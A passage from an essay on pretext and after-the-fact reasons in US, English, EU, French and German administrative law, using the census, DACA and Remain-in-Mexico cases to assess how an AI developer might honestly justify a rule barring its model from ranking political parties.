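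Thomas also feared that opponents of other policies would use the precedent to challenge them. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission reversed its policy on regulating internet providers, and a dissenting commissioner said the only reason was that President Obama had told it to. Thomas thought a court following Roberts's approach could have struck down that order as pretextual. Roberts's limits would make this difficult, because presidential pressure does not invalidate a decision and a challenger would have to show that the commission's published reasons had not mattered. But the limits do not fully address Thomas's concern, because even a challenger who eventually loses can delay a policy for months and force officials to testify.

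Justice Samuel Alito would have barred courts from reviewing the decision. Congress told the Secretary to conduct the census "in such form and content as he may determine", and in two centuries the Court had never heard a direct challenge to a census question. Alito warned that any of about 1,000 district judges might now order a cabinet officer to testify. He also argued that when the law leaves a decision entirely to an official, giving a reason that a court could evaluate does not make the decision reviewable. Seven justices held that the law did not leave this decision entirely to Ross, because the Census Act limits the Secretary's discretion in several ways, for example by directing him to use existing records where possible.

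Alito added that Ross was accountable to Congress and, through the President, to voters. That accountability also depends on officials giving their reasons honestly. Ross testified to a House committee in March 2019, but the committee did not obtain the documents it needed to check his testimony until 2022.

### Does the law forbid pretext?

*Reconceptualizing Pretext's Role in Administrative Law* (Murray 2020) is the most thorough attack on the decision. It argues that the Administrative Procedure Act does not forbid pretextual explanations. Since *United States v. Morgan* (1941), courts have generally refused to probe officials' mental processes. They also tolerate pretext in other areas of law. An arrest is lawful if the facts justify it, whatever the officer's motive, and courts can uphold a statute without asking why Congress really passed it. Murray thinks requiring an agency to give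 good reasons is valuable even when the agency does not believe them, because it makes the agency weigh the pros and cons.

The Act's sparse text does not settle the matter. Roberts relied on the first *Chenery* decision, which required an agency to clearly disclose the grounds on which it acted. An agency that publishes a ground it did not act on has not met that requirement. Thomas cited the same decision to argue that courts should stick to the record, so *Chenery* gives both sides some support.

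The comparison with arrests is weaker. Whether the facts justify an arrest does not depend on what the officer wanted, but Ross was choosing among several lawful options, and the best choice depended on what he wanted the data for. Murray's point about weighing pros and cons has the same problem. Ross compared four ways of supplying data to voting rights lawyers, so if he wanted the data for another purpose, he carefully compared the options against the wrong goal.

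Murray's practical objections are harder to answer. The Court's rule rejects an agency's explanation only if every reason given is false, so an agency can get around it by leaving out its main reason or by adding one minor true reason to several false ones. The rule therefore encourages officials to give more reasons. After a remand, an agency can return with a better pretext, and Murray expects any second inquiry into its sincerity to be largely a farce.

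Murray would treat pretext as courts treat it in employment discrimination cases. An employer who blames budget cuts for dismissing an incompetent worker has given a false reason, possibly out of kindness, but has not necessarily discriminated. A false or misleadingly incomplete reason would help challengers get discovery, but they would win only if they proved a motive that the law forbids, such as racial bias. This approach would cover half-truths, which the Court's rule misses. But an official whose hidden motive was lawful but embarrassing could deceive the public without consequence. Murray accepts this and suggests that a technical pretext may sometimes cause less political conflict than the truth. Ross would have won under this approach on Furman's findings, since the challengers had not proved discrimination.

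### After the remand

The government had told the justices that it had to finalize the census form by the end of June, and they ruled on June 27. President Trump announced that he had asked his lawyers whether they could delay the census, the legal journalist Amy Howe reported in *Opinion analysis*. Over the next two weeks, Trump contradicted the government's lawyers on Twitter, the government tried to replace those lawyers, and a judge blocked the move, according to *Reason* magazine (2019).

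On July 11 Trump gave up on the 2020 question. In an executive order, *Collecting Information About Citizenship Status in Connection With the Decennial Census* (2019), he told agencies to give the Commerce Department their citizenship records instead. He offered four reasons for wanting the data:

- to inform immigration policy;
- to plan public benefits;
- to estimate how many people were in the country unlawfully;
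- to let states draw legislative districts based on the number of eligible voters.

The reasons listed in Trump's order did not include enforcing the Voting Rights Act. This is weak evidence about Ross's motives, because the order came from Trump rather than Ross, after the case was over, and Trump still defended Ross's original explanation in it.

Five days later Furman signed a *Proposed Order* (2019) that permanently barred the question from the 2020 census. The Justice Department did not oppose the order, according to The Hill's *Judge signs order permanently blocking citizenship question from 2020 census*. In his executive order, Trump had also directed the Secretary to consider a citizenship question for 2030, but President Biden revoked the executive order in January 2021, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *POTUS issues EO 13880 on Collecting Information about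 Citizenship Status*.

The remand defeated the policy largely because the printing deadline left Ross only three days to offer new reasons. The SEC had two years after its 1943 defeat to reach the same result on new reasons. With more time, Ross might well have produced an explanation that survived review.

More evidence about Ross's original reasons emerged in 2022, after a House committee sued for documents that the Trump administration had withheld. *Investigation of Census Citizenship Question* (Maloney, 2022) describes several drafts of an August 2017 memo by James Uthmeier, a lawyer and political appointee at the Commerce Department. In the first draft, Uthmeier concluded that the government probably could not use citizenship data for apportionment, the division of House seats among the states, but he later removed this conclusion. He told Comstock in an email that Congress or possibly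 the President would decide whether to use the data that way, and wrote, "I think that's our hook here." He delivered the memo to Gore by hand, with a handwritten note that Ross thought the Justice Department had a legitimate use for the data in voting rights cases.

Carolyn Maloney, the Democrat who chaired the committee, concluded that apportionment appeared to be the true reason. The documents make this more likely, since they show Ross's staff working on apportionment months before the Justice Department requested anything. But a lawyer's memo about what the law permits does not prove what the client wants, and even the first draft listed voting rights enforcement among the possible uses. However, Uthmeier also noted in that draft that courts already considered the existing survey data reliable for voting rights cases, which undercuts the need the Justice Department later described.

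### Signs of pretext in a rule about political parties

Roberts's comparison of Ross's account with the evidence can serve as a checklist, though he did not offer it as one. The table applies it to the hypothetical company that gave users' trust as its reason for having its model decline to say which political party is better.

| Sign | In the census case | In the company |
|---|---|---|
| The decision came before the reason | Ross pursued the question from his first weeks in office, and voting rights came up much later. | Executives settle on the refusal in March, and nobody mentions trust until May. |
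| Staff went looking for a reason | Comstock set out to find the best rationale. | A manager asks the policy team for a justification that will read well. |
| Other reasons came first, and the decision stayed the same | Comstock tried two immigration agencies before anyone approached the Civil Rights Division. | Drafts of the specification cite legal risk, then factual errors, then trust, but the rule never changes. |
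| The decision-maker arranged the outside request | Ross called the Attorney General, and Commerce staff helped with the letter. | The company says an advisory group asked for the rule, but its own staff wrote the group's recommendation. |
| Nobody cared whether the decision served the reason | The Justice Department refused to discuss other sources of data. | The company never measures trust and turns down a trial of a milder rule. |

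Most of these signs have innocent explanations. Executives often sense that a rule is right before they can say why, and a good editor may try several justifications before finding the accurate one. Roberts relied on the signs together, and anyone judging a company should do the same. The last sign is probably the most informative, because people who act for a reason usually want to know whether it works.

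Roberts's test gives odd results if the company's files come to light. If the company really adopted the rule because of the model's factual errors, the only published reason was contrived, and the company would fail the test despite having a respectable reason. If executives mainly wanted to avoid a quarrel with the government but also cared a little about trust, the company would probably pass, although it had misled the public more seriously. Critics of a company need not copy this part of the law, because Roberts tolerated unstated reasons partly to keep judges from intruding on another branch of government, and that concern does not apply to a private developer. The company could avoid both problems by publishing the less flattering reason alongside the others.

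Critics of a private developer would have far more trouble getting the evidence. Nearly everything in the census column came from internal papers or testimony, and outsiders would usually need a leak or discovery in a lawsuit to get the same from a developer.

But they can test the model. If the company wants people of every political view to trust it, the model should refuse to choose between parties in any country, whoever is in power. If the model ranks foreign parties and refuses only where the company needs the government's goodwill, the published reason does not explain its behavior. Uneven training could produce the same pattern by accident, so the company should be allowed to show drafts or test results from before the launch.

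## DHS v. Regents and the choice between explaining an old decision and making a new one

An agency that loses in court because it explained a decision badly can explain it better, or it can make a new decision, as the SEC did after it first lost to Federal's managers. In 2018 the Department of Homeland Security tried to combine the two by defending an old decision with reasons suited to a new one. The Supreme Court rejected the attempt in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020).

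### Two memos about one program

President Obama's administration created Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) in 2012 for people who had entered the country unlawfully as children. The government agreed not to deport recipients for two years at a time. They could apply for work permits and qualified for benefits such as Social Security. About 700,000 people took part. A similar program for parents never took effect, because the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the Department of Homeland Security could not make millions of people eligible for benefits through such a program.

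In September 2017 Attorney General Jeff Sessions advised the department that DACA had the same legal defects. The next day Elaine Duke, the acting Secretary, ended the program in a memo that cited his letter and the court rulings and gave no other reason. People whose protection was about to expire could renew it once, and everyone else's would lapse.

Three district courts ruled against her. One of the judges, John Bates in Washington, found her legal conclusion "virtually unexplained" and vacated the decision in April 2018. He suspended his order for 90 days so that the department could end DACA again with a fuller explanation. Kirstjen Nielsen, who had become Secretary in the meantime, responded with a memo in June. She declined "to disturb" Duke's decision and gave three reasons why it was sound:

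- DACA was unlawful.
- Even if it was lawful, its legality was in serious doubt, and the department should avoid legally questionable policies.
- It was bad policy. Congress should decide whether to protect a whole class of people, officials should use their discretion case by case, and the government should send the message that it enforces immigration law against everyone.

She added that the hardship to people who had come to rely on DACA did not outweigh these reasons.

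### Two routes after a remand

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a majority of five, said that an agency in this position has two options. If its first explanation indicated the reason that determined the decision, the agency may elaborate on that reason but may not add others. Alternatively, it may take a new action. It is then not limited to its earlier reasons, but it must follow the procedure the law requires for such an action.

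If the original reason was good, amplifying it is easier than making a new decision, because the original date stands and the pending litigation can continue. Benjamin Eidelson, a Harvard law professor who represented some of the challengers, suggests three motives for Nielsen's choice in *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court* (2021). Appeals over Duke's memo were already under way, and a new decision could have sent the litigation back to the start. A new decision might also have required another six-month wind-down, and it would have drawn attention to policy reasons that the administration had so far avoided giving. Eidelson calls this speculation, but the government complained in a brief that a new decision would "reset" the litigation.

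Since Nielsen had chosen to explain Duke's decision, Roberts held her to Duke's reason, which was that DACA was unlawful. Nielsen's first reason repeated it. Her second, that DACA's legality was in doubt, sounds similar, but an agency that only doubts a program's legality can choose to leave it alone, which it presumably can't do once it has found the program illegal. Her third reason was policy, and Roberts found none of her policy arguments in Duke's memo. He therefore excluded the second and third reasons as post hoc rationalizations.

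The remaining reason did not justify ending all of DACA. The Fifth Circuit's ruling, on which Sessions relied, was about benefits such as work permits. It gave Duke no reason to end the protection from deportation as well, and she never considered keeping that protection. Roberts compared this to *State Farm*, in which a safety agency concluded that automatic seatbelts would not work and dropped the whole rule, even though carmakers could also have met it with airbags. Duke had also ignored the people who had enrolled in degree programs, started businesses or bought homes in reliance on DACA.

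Justice Thomas, in dissent, thought DACA's illegality was sufficient reason for Duke to rescind it. The majority did not decide whether DACA was legal. Dorf on Law's *United States v. Texas, Regents, and the Roberts Legacy on DACA* (2023) recounts that Texas judge Andrew Hanen concluded it was not. Duke's legal conclusion may have been correct, but it would not have explained her whole decision.

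### Telling amplification from a new reason

Bates had been willing to consider more of Nielsen's reasons. In *Trustees of Princeton University v. United States of America* (2018), his ruling on her memo in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, he excluded only the wish to send a message. He accepted the others as amplification because he found something like each in Duke's memo or Sessions's letter. Duke had noted, for example, that Congress had repeatedly rejected similar legislation and that officials were supposed to judge each case individually. Nielsen still lost, partly because Bates thought most of her policy reasons were the old legal argument in a new form.

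Duke had raised these subjects, as Bates said, but she raised case-by-case judgment as part of the argument that DACA was unlawful, while Nielsen offered it as a reason to end even a lawful program. The shared topic is therefore not enough to show that Nielsen was explaining Duke's reasons. Roberts's reasoning implies, though he did not say so, that a better test is whether the later argument would still support the decision if the original reason were false. Nielsen's second and third reasons would, so they were new, and she said as much when she wrote that she would end DACA whether or not the courts upheld it. A detailed account of which statute DACA violated would support ending the program only if it was illegal, so that account would count as amplification.

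This test works poorly when the original reason is vague, because an agency can present almost anything as an elaboration of it. Sessions had written that proper enforcement of the immigration laws was critical to the "national interest". Bates refused to accept the wish to send a message as an elaboration of so vague a phrase.

Similarly, a second document is a new action if it would produce the same result by itself after a court struck out the first decision. Nielsen's memo would not have, because declining to disturb a decision has no effect once the decision is gone. Her department evidently read the memo that way in 2018, when it asked Bates to leave Duke's decision in place. Eidelson (2020) points out in *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents* that the department would not have needed his permission if Nielsen had ended DACA herself. The government later told the Supreme Court that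 her memo was a decision in its own right, but Roberts held the government to the memo's wording.

The ruling also affects remand without vacatur, which leaves an agency's old rule in force. The agency will be tempted to add reasons for that rule, but after *Regents* it has to adopt the rule again before those reasons count. Chris Walker saw this consequence at the time and called the decision a newly vigorous version of *Chenery*, according to the administrative law blog Notice & Comment.

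### Does the ban apply to the head of an agency?

Justice Kavanaugh thought the Court should have considered Nielsen's memo. In a separate opinion, he argued that the ban on late reasons was aimed at lawyers and judges, who have no authority to make an agency's policy. Nielsen had that authority. He quoted an appeals court's remark that the ban "is not a time barrier" that freezes an agency's judgment. When a court finds an explanation inadequate, it normally asks the agency's officials for a better one, so he saw little sense in ignoring a cabinet secretary's explanation and then asking her department for another.

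He accepted that courts may be stricter when an agency has decided an individual's case, because such a decision settles past rights and the person is entitled to a fair process. But the end of DACA was a policy with continuing effects. He thought it did not matter whether the latest official explanation was two years old or three, as long as it was reasonable and the agency had followed the required procedure.

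This objection is strong if the ban exists to stop courts from taking over an agency's judgment, as Frankfurter argued in 1943, because nobody had taken over Nielsen's. Roberts replied that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker", and noted that the Court had once rejected affidavits that officials themselves had prepared for a lawsuit. He also gave three purposes of the ban that apply to officials as much as to lawyers. It gives the public a chance to respond to new reasons, because the agency must decide again before using them. It makes an agency's stated reasons less likely to be positions adopted for litigation. It also spares courts and challengers from having to address reasons that keep changing.

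Roberts devoted about a sentence to each purpose, which made it easy to accuse him of formalism. Eidelson defends him with the facts that the opinion left out. When the administration ended DACA, it insisted that it had no choice. The White House press secretary called it "a legal decision", and in January 2018 Nielsen told a Senate committee that the problem was for Congress to fix. Five months later, she wrote in her memo that she would end DACA as a matter of policy anyway. Eidelson searched a database of nearly 3,000 American newspapers and found no mention of the memo in the week after it. Sessions and Nielsen kept giving the legal reason in public.

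If the Court had upheld the decision on Nielsen's policy reasons, the administration would have won with an argument that few voters had heard. The administration could also have told voters that the courts had confirmed its legal argument. Krent (2022) thinks the lack of publicity is effective support for Eidelson's claim that the public is less likely to learn of substitute reasons.

Eidelson discusses the fear that agencies will offer litigating positions as their reasons, and he concedes that agencies always write their reasons with judges in mind. Like Levin, he worries about officials who are defending an existing decision. Officials who have to abandon that decision and make a new one can more easily add exceptions or change the terms.

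Eidelson is hardly neutral, since he co-wrote a brief whose three purposes match Roberts's. His history still makes Roberts's reply much more convincing, at least for DACA. It supports the general rule less strongly, because most agency decisions attract no public attention whether the agency makes them once or twice. Eidelson himself thinks that sending those decisions back for the sake of political accountability would waste resources.

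Kavanaugh predicted that the remand would cause only "some delay", because the department could relabel and reissue Nielsen's memo. The government had also told the Court that there was no basis for expecting it to change its position. But the Trump administration did not end DACA a second time before it left office in January 2021. Eidelson infers that it was unwilling to take public responsibility for ending the program by choice. He may be right, but the Court ruled less than five months before a presidential election, and the department may have run out of time.

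Either way, the outcome is better evidence for remands than *Chenery*, where the SEC reached the same result twice. It should also caution judges against calling a bad explanation harmless because the agency promises to do the same thing again. Justice Alito saw the delay itself as the injury, complaining that the courts had kept the administration from ending DACA for an entire presidential term without ever holding that the program could not be ended.

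### Biden v. Texas

The next administration made a new decision instead. Under the Migrant Protection Protocols, which began in December 2018, the government sent migrants back to Mexico to wait for their immigration hearings. Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas ended the policy in a memo of June 1, 2021. According to a summary of the Fifth Circuit's *Texas v. Biden* (2021), a district judge vacated that decision and told the department to carry out the Protocols in good faith or take a new action that complied with the law. The department appealed, and on October 29, while the appeal was pending, Mayorkas rescinded the June memo and issued another "hereby terminating" the Protocols, with additional reasons.

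The Fifth Circuit held that the October memo had no present legal effect and that the June 1 decision was the only action under review. It thought Mayorkas had merely continued that decision, because he had not reconsidered it with an open mind. That suspicion was understandable, since his preference was well known and the administration had said that the Protocols did not fit its values.

In his *Brief of Professor Benjamin Eidelson as Amicus Curiae in Support of Reversal*, filed in the Supreme Court in March 2022, Eidelson argued that open-mindedness was the wrong test. Officials seldom approach an important policy without a preference, and a judge who finds a gap in their explanation gives them little reason to abandon the policy. He compared the October memo to a wedding, where the priest marries the couple by pronouncing them married, not by having decided to earlier. He also stressed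 that Mayorkas had given up the chance to defend the June memo. After October 29, the government could at best hope that courts would eventually uphold the new decision from its own, later date.

The Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit in June 2022, with Roberts again writing for a majority of five, this time including Kavanaugh. According to Willamette Law Online's *Biden v. Texas* (2022), the Court accepted the October memo as a final action under *Regents* because Mayorkas had given "new reasons absent from" the first memo. New reasons alone cannot have been sufficient, since the Court had excluded the ones Nielsen gave to defend Duke's decision. Mayorkas had used his to end the policy a second time.

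Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Biden v. Texas* notes that the Court left the district court to decide whether the October reasons were good enough. A new action can still fail because its reasons are weak or, as in the census case, a pretext.

An official who never wavered can pass this test by wording the decision as a new one, which may make the test seem too easy. The Fifth Circuit's alternative, however, would have required judges to assess how open an official's mind was. It would also have left an agency that still believed in its policy with no reliable way to correct a bad explanation.

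### Three responses to critics of the party rule

Suppose that on March 1 the company barred its model from saying which political party is better and publicly gave users' trust as the reason. In October, critics accuse it of protecting the governing party. *Regents* does not bind the company, but by analogy it suggests what the company can honestly claim in each of three responses.

The company might give more detail about trust by explaining that it interviewed users in February, and that those who saw the model favor a rival party stopped believing its answers on other subjects too. This is amplification, because the interviews would be irrelevant if trust were not the concern. The company may say that this loss of trust is why the model has refused since March. If it conducted the interviews in September, it may say only that they support its original reason, because it could not have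 relied on them in March.

The company might instead keep the March rule and say that the model makes too many factual errors when it compares parties. That would justify the refusal even if nobody's trust were at stake, so it is a new reason for an old decision, like Nielsen's. The company may say that it now sees another advantage in the rule, but it may say that the model refused in July because of errors only if it can produce evidence of this from before March. A court following *Regents* would exclude the late reason even with such evidence, although English courts are more flexible. The company's critics could reasonably accept the evidence and still blame the company for publishing only part of its reasoning.

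The third possibility is to make a new decision. On November 1 the company replaces the March rule. Under the new rule, the model will not say which party is better, because in October's tests it got important facts wrong in one in six comparisons. The company will repeat the tests every three months and drop the rule once errors are rare. A user might see the same refusal on October 31 and November 1, but the company may cite errors only for the second. For the previous eight months, it has to defend the rule on grounds of trust or admit that its reason was poor. As Eidelson says of Duke and Nielsen, one official's later care does not make another's earlier decision less arbitrary. The company should also keep the March text public, so that readers can check which reason applied when.

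The company's executives may have wanted to keep the refusal all along, but after *Biden v. Texas* that is not an objection in itself. A more serious problem is that they can make a new decision so easily. Mayorkas had to abandon his first memo and start again in court, whereas the company only has to publish a newly dated page. Critics should therefore check whether the new reason commits the company to anything. If the company announces a new rule in November, runs no tests and leaves the refusal as broad as before, it has given the second response, even if it calls it a new decision.

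## Late reasons in English and EU law

English judges, like American ones, distrust late reasons, but they decide case by case whether to admit them. If the company that refuses to compare political parties could show that its engineers had seen the factual errors before March, an English court would at least look at the evidence, while an American court following *Regents* would not. EU courts are stricter than English ones and come closer to the American rule.

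### The housing officer's affidavit

The main English precedent is *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov*, which the Court of Appeal decided in November 1995. The applicant had moved to London from Greece and asked the council for emergency housing. The council wrote to Greece to check his account, got no reply, and refused him on the ground that he had made himself homeless intentionally. According to vLex's *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov*, its stated reason was that his family could reasonably have stayed where they were, and that it was not satisfied they had been harassed. After he sued, an officer swore an affidavit giving a different reason, that the applicant had accommodation available in Greece.

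The Housing Act 1985 required the council to give its reasons at the same time as its decision. Lord Justice Hutchison held that a court may admit later evidence to elucidate those reasons and, exceptionally, to correct or add to them. He had in mind slips such as a missing word or an unclear phrase. Such evidence should generally provide "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction". The council could not rely on the affidavit because it contradicted the letter. The High Court later quoted Hutchison's conclusions in full in *Nash v Chelsea College of Art and Design* (2001).

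The court excluded the reason in the officer's affidavit, even though nobody had challenged the officer's honesty and this was apparently the real reason, which the one in the letter was not. Hutchison explained that people need reasons to judge whether a challenge is worth bringing, and that officials who can replace their reasons later will be careless the first time. He also expected challengers to suspect that late reasons were second thoughts, and to ask for documents and cross-examination, which English courts usually avoid in such cases.

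The affidavit did count against the council. It disowned the reasons in the council's letter, which left the decision with no reasons at all, and the court quashed the decision, ending its legal effect. An official in this position does better by standing by a false letter than by correcting it. That result is uncomfortable, though less so because English law separately requires authorities to tell the court the truth.

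Hutchison did not want to discourage authorities from explaining themselves before anyone sues. Letters between the two sides often clear up a misunderstanding or persuade the authority to reconsider, and he thought them "very different" from an affidavit filed during a lawsuit.

### A list of factors from an art school

In *Nash*, a student named Aletta Nash complained that examiners at Chelsea College of Art and Design had not properly allowed for difficulties in her life, including the deaths of her mother and grandmother, when they marked her second year. A committee heard her appeal in June 2000 and rejected it in a letter that discussed only inconsistencies in the records of an earlier meeting. Her lawyers asked why the committee had ignored her main arguments. On October 3, a few days after she filed a claim to avoid missing the deadline, the head of the college sent her a much fuller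 explanation. He had not sat on the committee and was disqualified from doing so, but its chairman later confirmed the explanation in a witness statement.

Justice Stanley Burnton concluded from the earlier cases that if a statute requires reasons to accompany a decision, a court should accept later ones only in exceptional circumstances, if at all. In other cases it should be cautious and consider:

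- whether the new reasons are consistent with the original ones;
- whether they are clearly the original reasons of the whole committee;
- whether there is a real risk that someone composed them afterward to support the decision;
- how long the authority took to give them;
- whether it gave them after a lawsuit began, which calls for special care, or while the two sides were still trying to clarify the decision.

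He added that courts should demand more when important rights are at stake, as in asylum cases, and should demand less from occasional committee members than from lawyers.

He accepted the October letter "with considerable hesitation". The committee had obviously discussed more than the records showed, nobody questioned the chairman's good faith, and the marks could have only a marginal effect on Nash's degree.

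This was generous to the college, whose lawyers had defended the first letter in September without mentioning any other reasons and had seen a draft of her claim before the second letter went out. The length of the hearing makes it likely that the committee considered her arguments, but is poor evidence of why it rejected them. Burnton answered that there were few possible reasons for rejecting her main complaint, so the committee could hardly have had others in mind. A decision about policy would seldom have so few possible reasons.

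### The Court of Appeal's recent guidance

The Court of Appeal summarized the law on late reasons in seven points in *United Trade Action Group v TfL* (2021). During the pandemic, Transport for London (TfL) had kept taxis out of sections of a main road in the City of London. Taxi groups sued, and a TfL witness defended the policy in two long statements. The trial judge reviewed them line by line and excluded all or part of 27 paragraphs as after-the-fact justification.

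The appeal judges ruled for TfL on other grounds, so their points on evidence did not decide the case. According to the text on BAILII, a free online library of judgments, they urged caution because an explanation written after a decision cannot have played any part in it. Courts will not generally admit evidence that conflicts with the record made at the time, and they should not usually let an authority use later explanations to fill "a vacuum or near-vacuum" of reasoning. But the judges also discouraged editing statements line by line. A court can usually read the whole statement, hear the arguments and disregard whatever does not help.

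The appeal judges in *United Trade Action Group Ltd v Transport for London* would have been inclined to admit the excluded evidence, including a claim that TfL had "very much discussed" the needs of disabled people when it drew up its guidance. They thought this fitted the documents of the time. The example is troubling because almost any official can say later that a neglected subject was much discussed, and the claim is hard to disprove without good notes. The judgment also quotes a judge's warning from an earlier case that second attempts at reasons are likely to look self-serving and often draw attention to what was missing from the first.

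The Court of Appeal applied its seven points in 2022 in *R (on the application of Sahota) v Herefordshire Council*, as reported by Estates Gazette. The case, a neighborhood dispute over a cattle shed, depended on whether manure would pollute the River Wye. The council's ecology officer had advised that there would be no significant effect, and explained that advice more fully in a witness statement after the objector sued. The court allowed the statement because it helped clarify what the planning committee had been told. No statute required the council to give reasons in such a case, which made this case easier than *Ermakov*.

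### When the decision survives anyway

An English court does not have to quash a decision just because the authority explained it badly. In a 2013 planning case against Cornwall Council, the Court of Appeal refused to let the council contradict its own formal record. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons* (2013), judges usually accept an authority's version of the facts because they rarely hear witnesses in these cases, and in return they hold the authority to its records. The court still let the decision stand, partly because the council had by then made it again with proper reasons.

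Parliament has since gone further by adding section 31(2A) to the Senior Courts Act 1981. Under that section, a court must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the error. A judge who refuses to treat a late explanation as the reason for the original decision may therefore still consider it as evidence of what the authority would have decided anyway.

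In the Hippolyte case of 2025, the Home Secretary had refused permanent residence under the Windrush Scheme to an applicant from St Lucia, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Substantially Different?* (2026) recounts. The Court of Appeal overturned a finding that the result would have been the same, apparently for the first time, according to Administrative Court Blog's *First appellate reversal of “no substantial difference” finding* (2025). It expected an authority to support such a claim with evidence, normally a witness statement, so an assurance from the authority's lawyer will rarely be enough. The test is still easier for authorities to meet than the rule in *Calcutt*, where the US Supreme Court required the agency to reconsider the matter itself.

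### The duty of candour

English judges can consider late statements partly because public authorities owe the court a duty of candour. In judicial review, unlike in ordinary lawsuits, nobody has to hand over documents unless the judge orders it, but each side must volunteer relevant information, including whatever hurts its own case. *The Administrative Court Judicial Review Guide 2025* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025) explains that an authority must identify the reasoning behind its decision and may not disclose documents selectively. The authority may also have to point out why a damaging document matters. The duty continues throughout the case, but it is "self policing", so the court relies on officials and their lawyers to search honestly.

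*Citizens UK v SSHD* (2018) concerned unaccompanied children in a migrant camp at Calais. When France cleared the camp in 2016, British officials set up a quick process to decide which of the children could join relatives in Britain. They recorded their reasons for each refusal in a spreadsheet, so briefly that the French authorities asked for more. A High Court judge believed the reasons were brief because the work was urgent and the French wanted them brief. But officials had not told the court everything, and in emails from the time they had declined to say more partly because fuller reasons might expose the decisions to legal challenge.

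Lord Justice Singh replied that people are owed reasons so that they can tell whether they have grounds for a challenge. He found the process unfair and the breach of candour serious, though not deliberate. Because the process was long over, the court granted only a declaration that it had been unlawful. It also ordered the Home Secretary to pay half of the other side's costs. Mondaq's *Administrative court gives strong guidance on the duty of candour* describes another case with a heavier penalty, in which a minister apologized and agreed to pay some of the claimants' costs on a more generous scale.

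The Calais emails reached the court by chance, through an unrelated case, a year after the first hearing. The duty of candour can uncover a real reason that no published document contains, but here it did so only after that chance disclosure. American discovery is more intrusive and would have depended less on the officials' own search, although the census case before Judge Furman suggests that uncovering the real reason this way takes a lot of litigation.

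Holding authorities to their published reasons can also weaken the duty to give reasons. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes a challenge in which the government did not have to disclose officials' advice to a minister, because the case would depend on the minister's published letter. That makes sense if the only issue is whether the letter is good enough, but challengers who suspect that the letter is a pretext need to see the advice.

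### The EU rule

The EU's treaties require its institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts. In *Michel v Parliament* (1981), about a man turned away from a recruitment competition, the Court of Justice held that an institution must in principle give a person its reasons together with the decision. If it fails to, it cannot fix this by disclosing the reasons in court.

The Court applied this to a much larger dispute in *Elf Aquitaine v Commission* (2011). The European Commission had fined the oil company Elf Aquitaine and a chemicals subsidiary €45 million for the subsidiary's part in a cartel. Elf owned about 98% of the subsidiary, so the Commission presumed that Elf controlled its conduct. Elf submitted detailed evidence to rebut the presumption, and the Commission dismissed it with a few repetitive assertions. The Court did not find Elf innocent, but it annulled the decision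 as far as it concerned Elf because the Commission had not explained why it found the evidence unpersuasive.

An institution may still clarify its reasons in court if the original statement was adequate. In disputes with their own staff, institutions have sometimes been able to expand on inadequate reasons, but not to supply reasons where they had given none. In *DIR International Film v Commission* (2000), the Court of Justice held that a court reviewing legality cannot substitute its own reasoning for that of the decision's author. Frankfurter wrote something very close to this in 1943. After an annulment, the institution can usually decide again and may reach the same result.

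This clearly helps the person affected. Elf, for example, could read the decision and know what it had to attack. But an institution with a perfectly good reason can lose because it wrote the reason down badly. How much it has to write depends on the context. A decision that follows settled practice can be brief, but one that goes noticeably further than earlier decisions needs a fuller explanation.

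### Misuse of powers

The EU's counterpart to the American law on pretext is misuse of powers, which it took from French administrative law. An institution misuses its powers if it acts solely or mainly for a purpose other than the one it states, or to evade a procedure that the treaties prescribe. The challenger has to show this with objective, relevant and consistent evidence.

*Giuffrida v Council* (1976) is one of the few challenges to succeed. An unsuccessful candidate for a post at the Council of the European Communities complained that the winner had been chosen in advance. The Court found that the Council had held the competition solely to give the post to an official who was already doing the work. It annulled the appointment, although rewarding that official might have been sensible.

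The word "mainly" makes this test broader than the one Roberts used in the census case, because a genuine but minor reason would not save a decision that mainly served another purpose. In practice, the EU test is hard to meet because challengers seldom have internal papers and, unlike Ross's challengers, must prove which purpose was the institution's main one.

### France and Germany

French courts give authorities much more freedom to change their reasons. In *Hallal* (2004), the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, allowed an authority to defend a decision in court with a different reason from the one it first gave, even for the first time on appeal. The new reason must rest on the situation that existed when the authority made its decision. The judge gives the challenger a chance to respond, checks that the reason could lawfully support the decision, and asks whether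 the authority would have made the same decision on that reason alone. The substitution must not deprive the challenger of a procedural safeguard attached to the new reason.

This rule would have saved the SEC and Federal's managers several years. Its weakness is that the judge has to guess what the authority would have done. A French judge might well have upheld the end of DACA on the policy reasons in Nielsen's memo, although her department never issued a new decision ending the program for those reasons.

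German law is between the two. An authority can supply missing reasons until the end of the last court proceeding that examines the facts. If it had discretion, it can also add to its considerations in court, but it cannot exercise its discretion for the first time there or replace the core of its reasoning. The added grounds must already have existed when it decided, must not change the nature of the decision, and must not make it harder for the person affected to defend themselves.

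| | Who may give the late reason | How late | How far it may move | If the reasons fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The agency | Any time, if it only explains the original reason | It may elaborate, but a new reason needs a new decision | The court sends the decision back and often nullifies it |
| England | Anyone who can show what the decision-makers thought | During the lawsuit, with growing suspicion | It may elucidate and, exceptionally, correct or add | The court may quash the decision, unless the outcome would very likely have been the same |
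| European Union | The institution | Reasons must normally come with the decision | It may clarify adequate reasons | The court annuls the decision, and the institution may decide again |
| France | The authority | Even on appeal | It may be a different reason, under the *Hallal* conditions | The court annuls the decision if no valid reason supports it |
| Germany | The authority | Until the last court has examined the facts | It may supplement the original reasoning but not replace its core | The court annuls the decision |

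### A developer that explains itself briefly

A developer that updates its models every few months may publish a rule with two sentences of explanation and add detail when people ask. The EU rule would suit such a developer poorly because, to be safe, it would have to hold back its own rule until it had written a full defense. The French rule is too lenient for a company that no judge oversees, because the company itself would decide whether it would have made the same rule for the new reason, and it would presumably always decide that it would have.

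The English approach suits such a developer best. Short reasons are acceptable, and later detail counts for more if it is consistent with them, comes soon, and responds to an ordinary user question rather than a scandal. A rule published without any reason would be close to the Court of Appeal's near-vacuum, and the developer could not expect much trust in a later explanation. But English judges extend this tolerance to authorities that owe them candour. A developer that asks for the same tolerance should in return publish the drafts and test results behind its explanation, including those that do not fit it.

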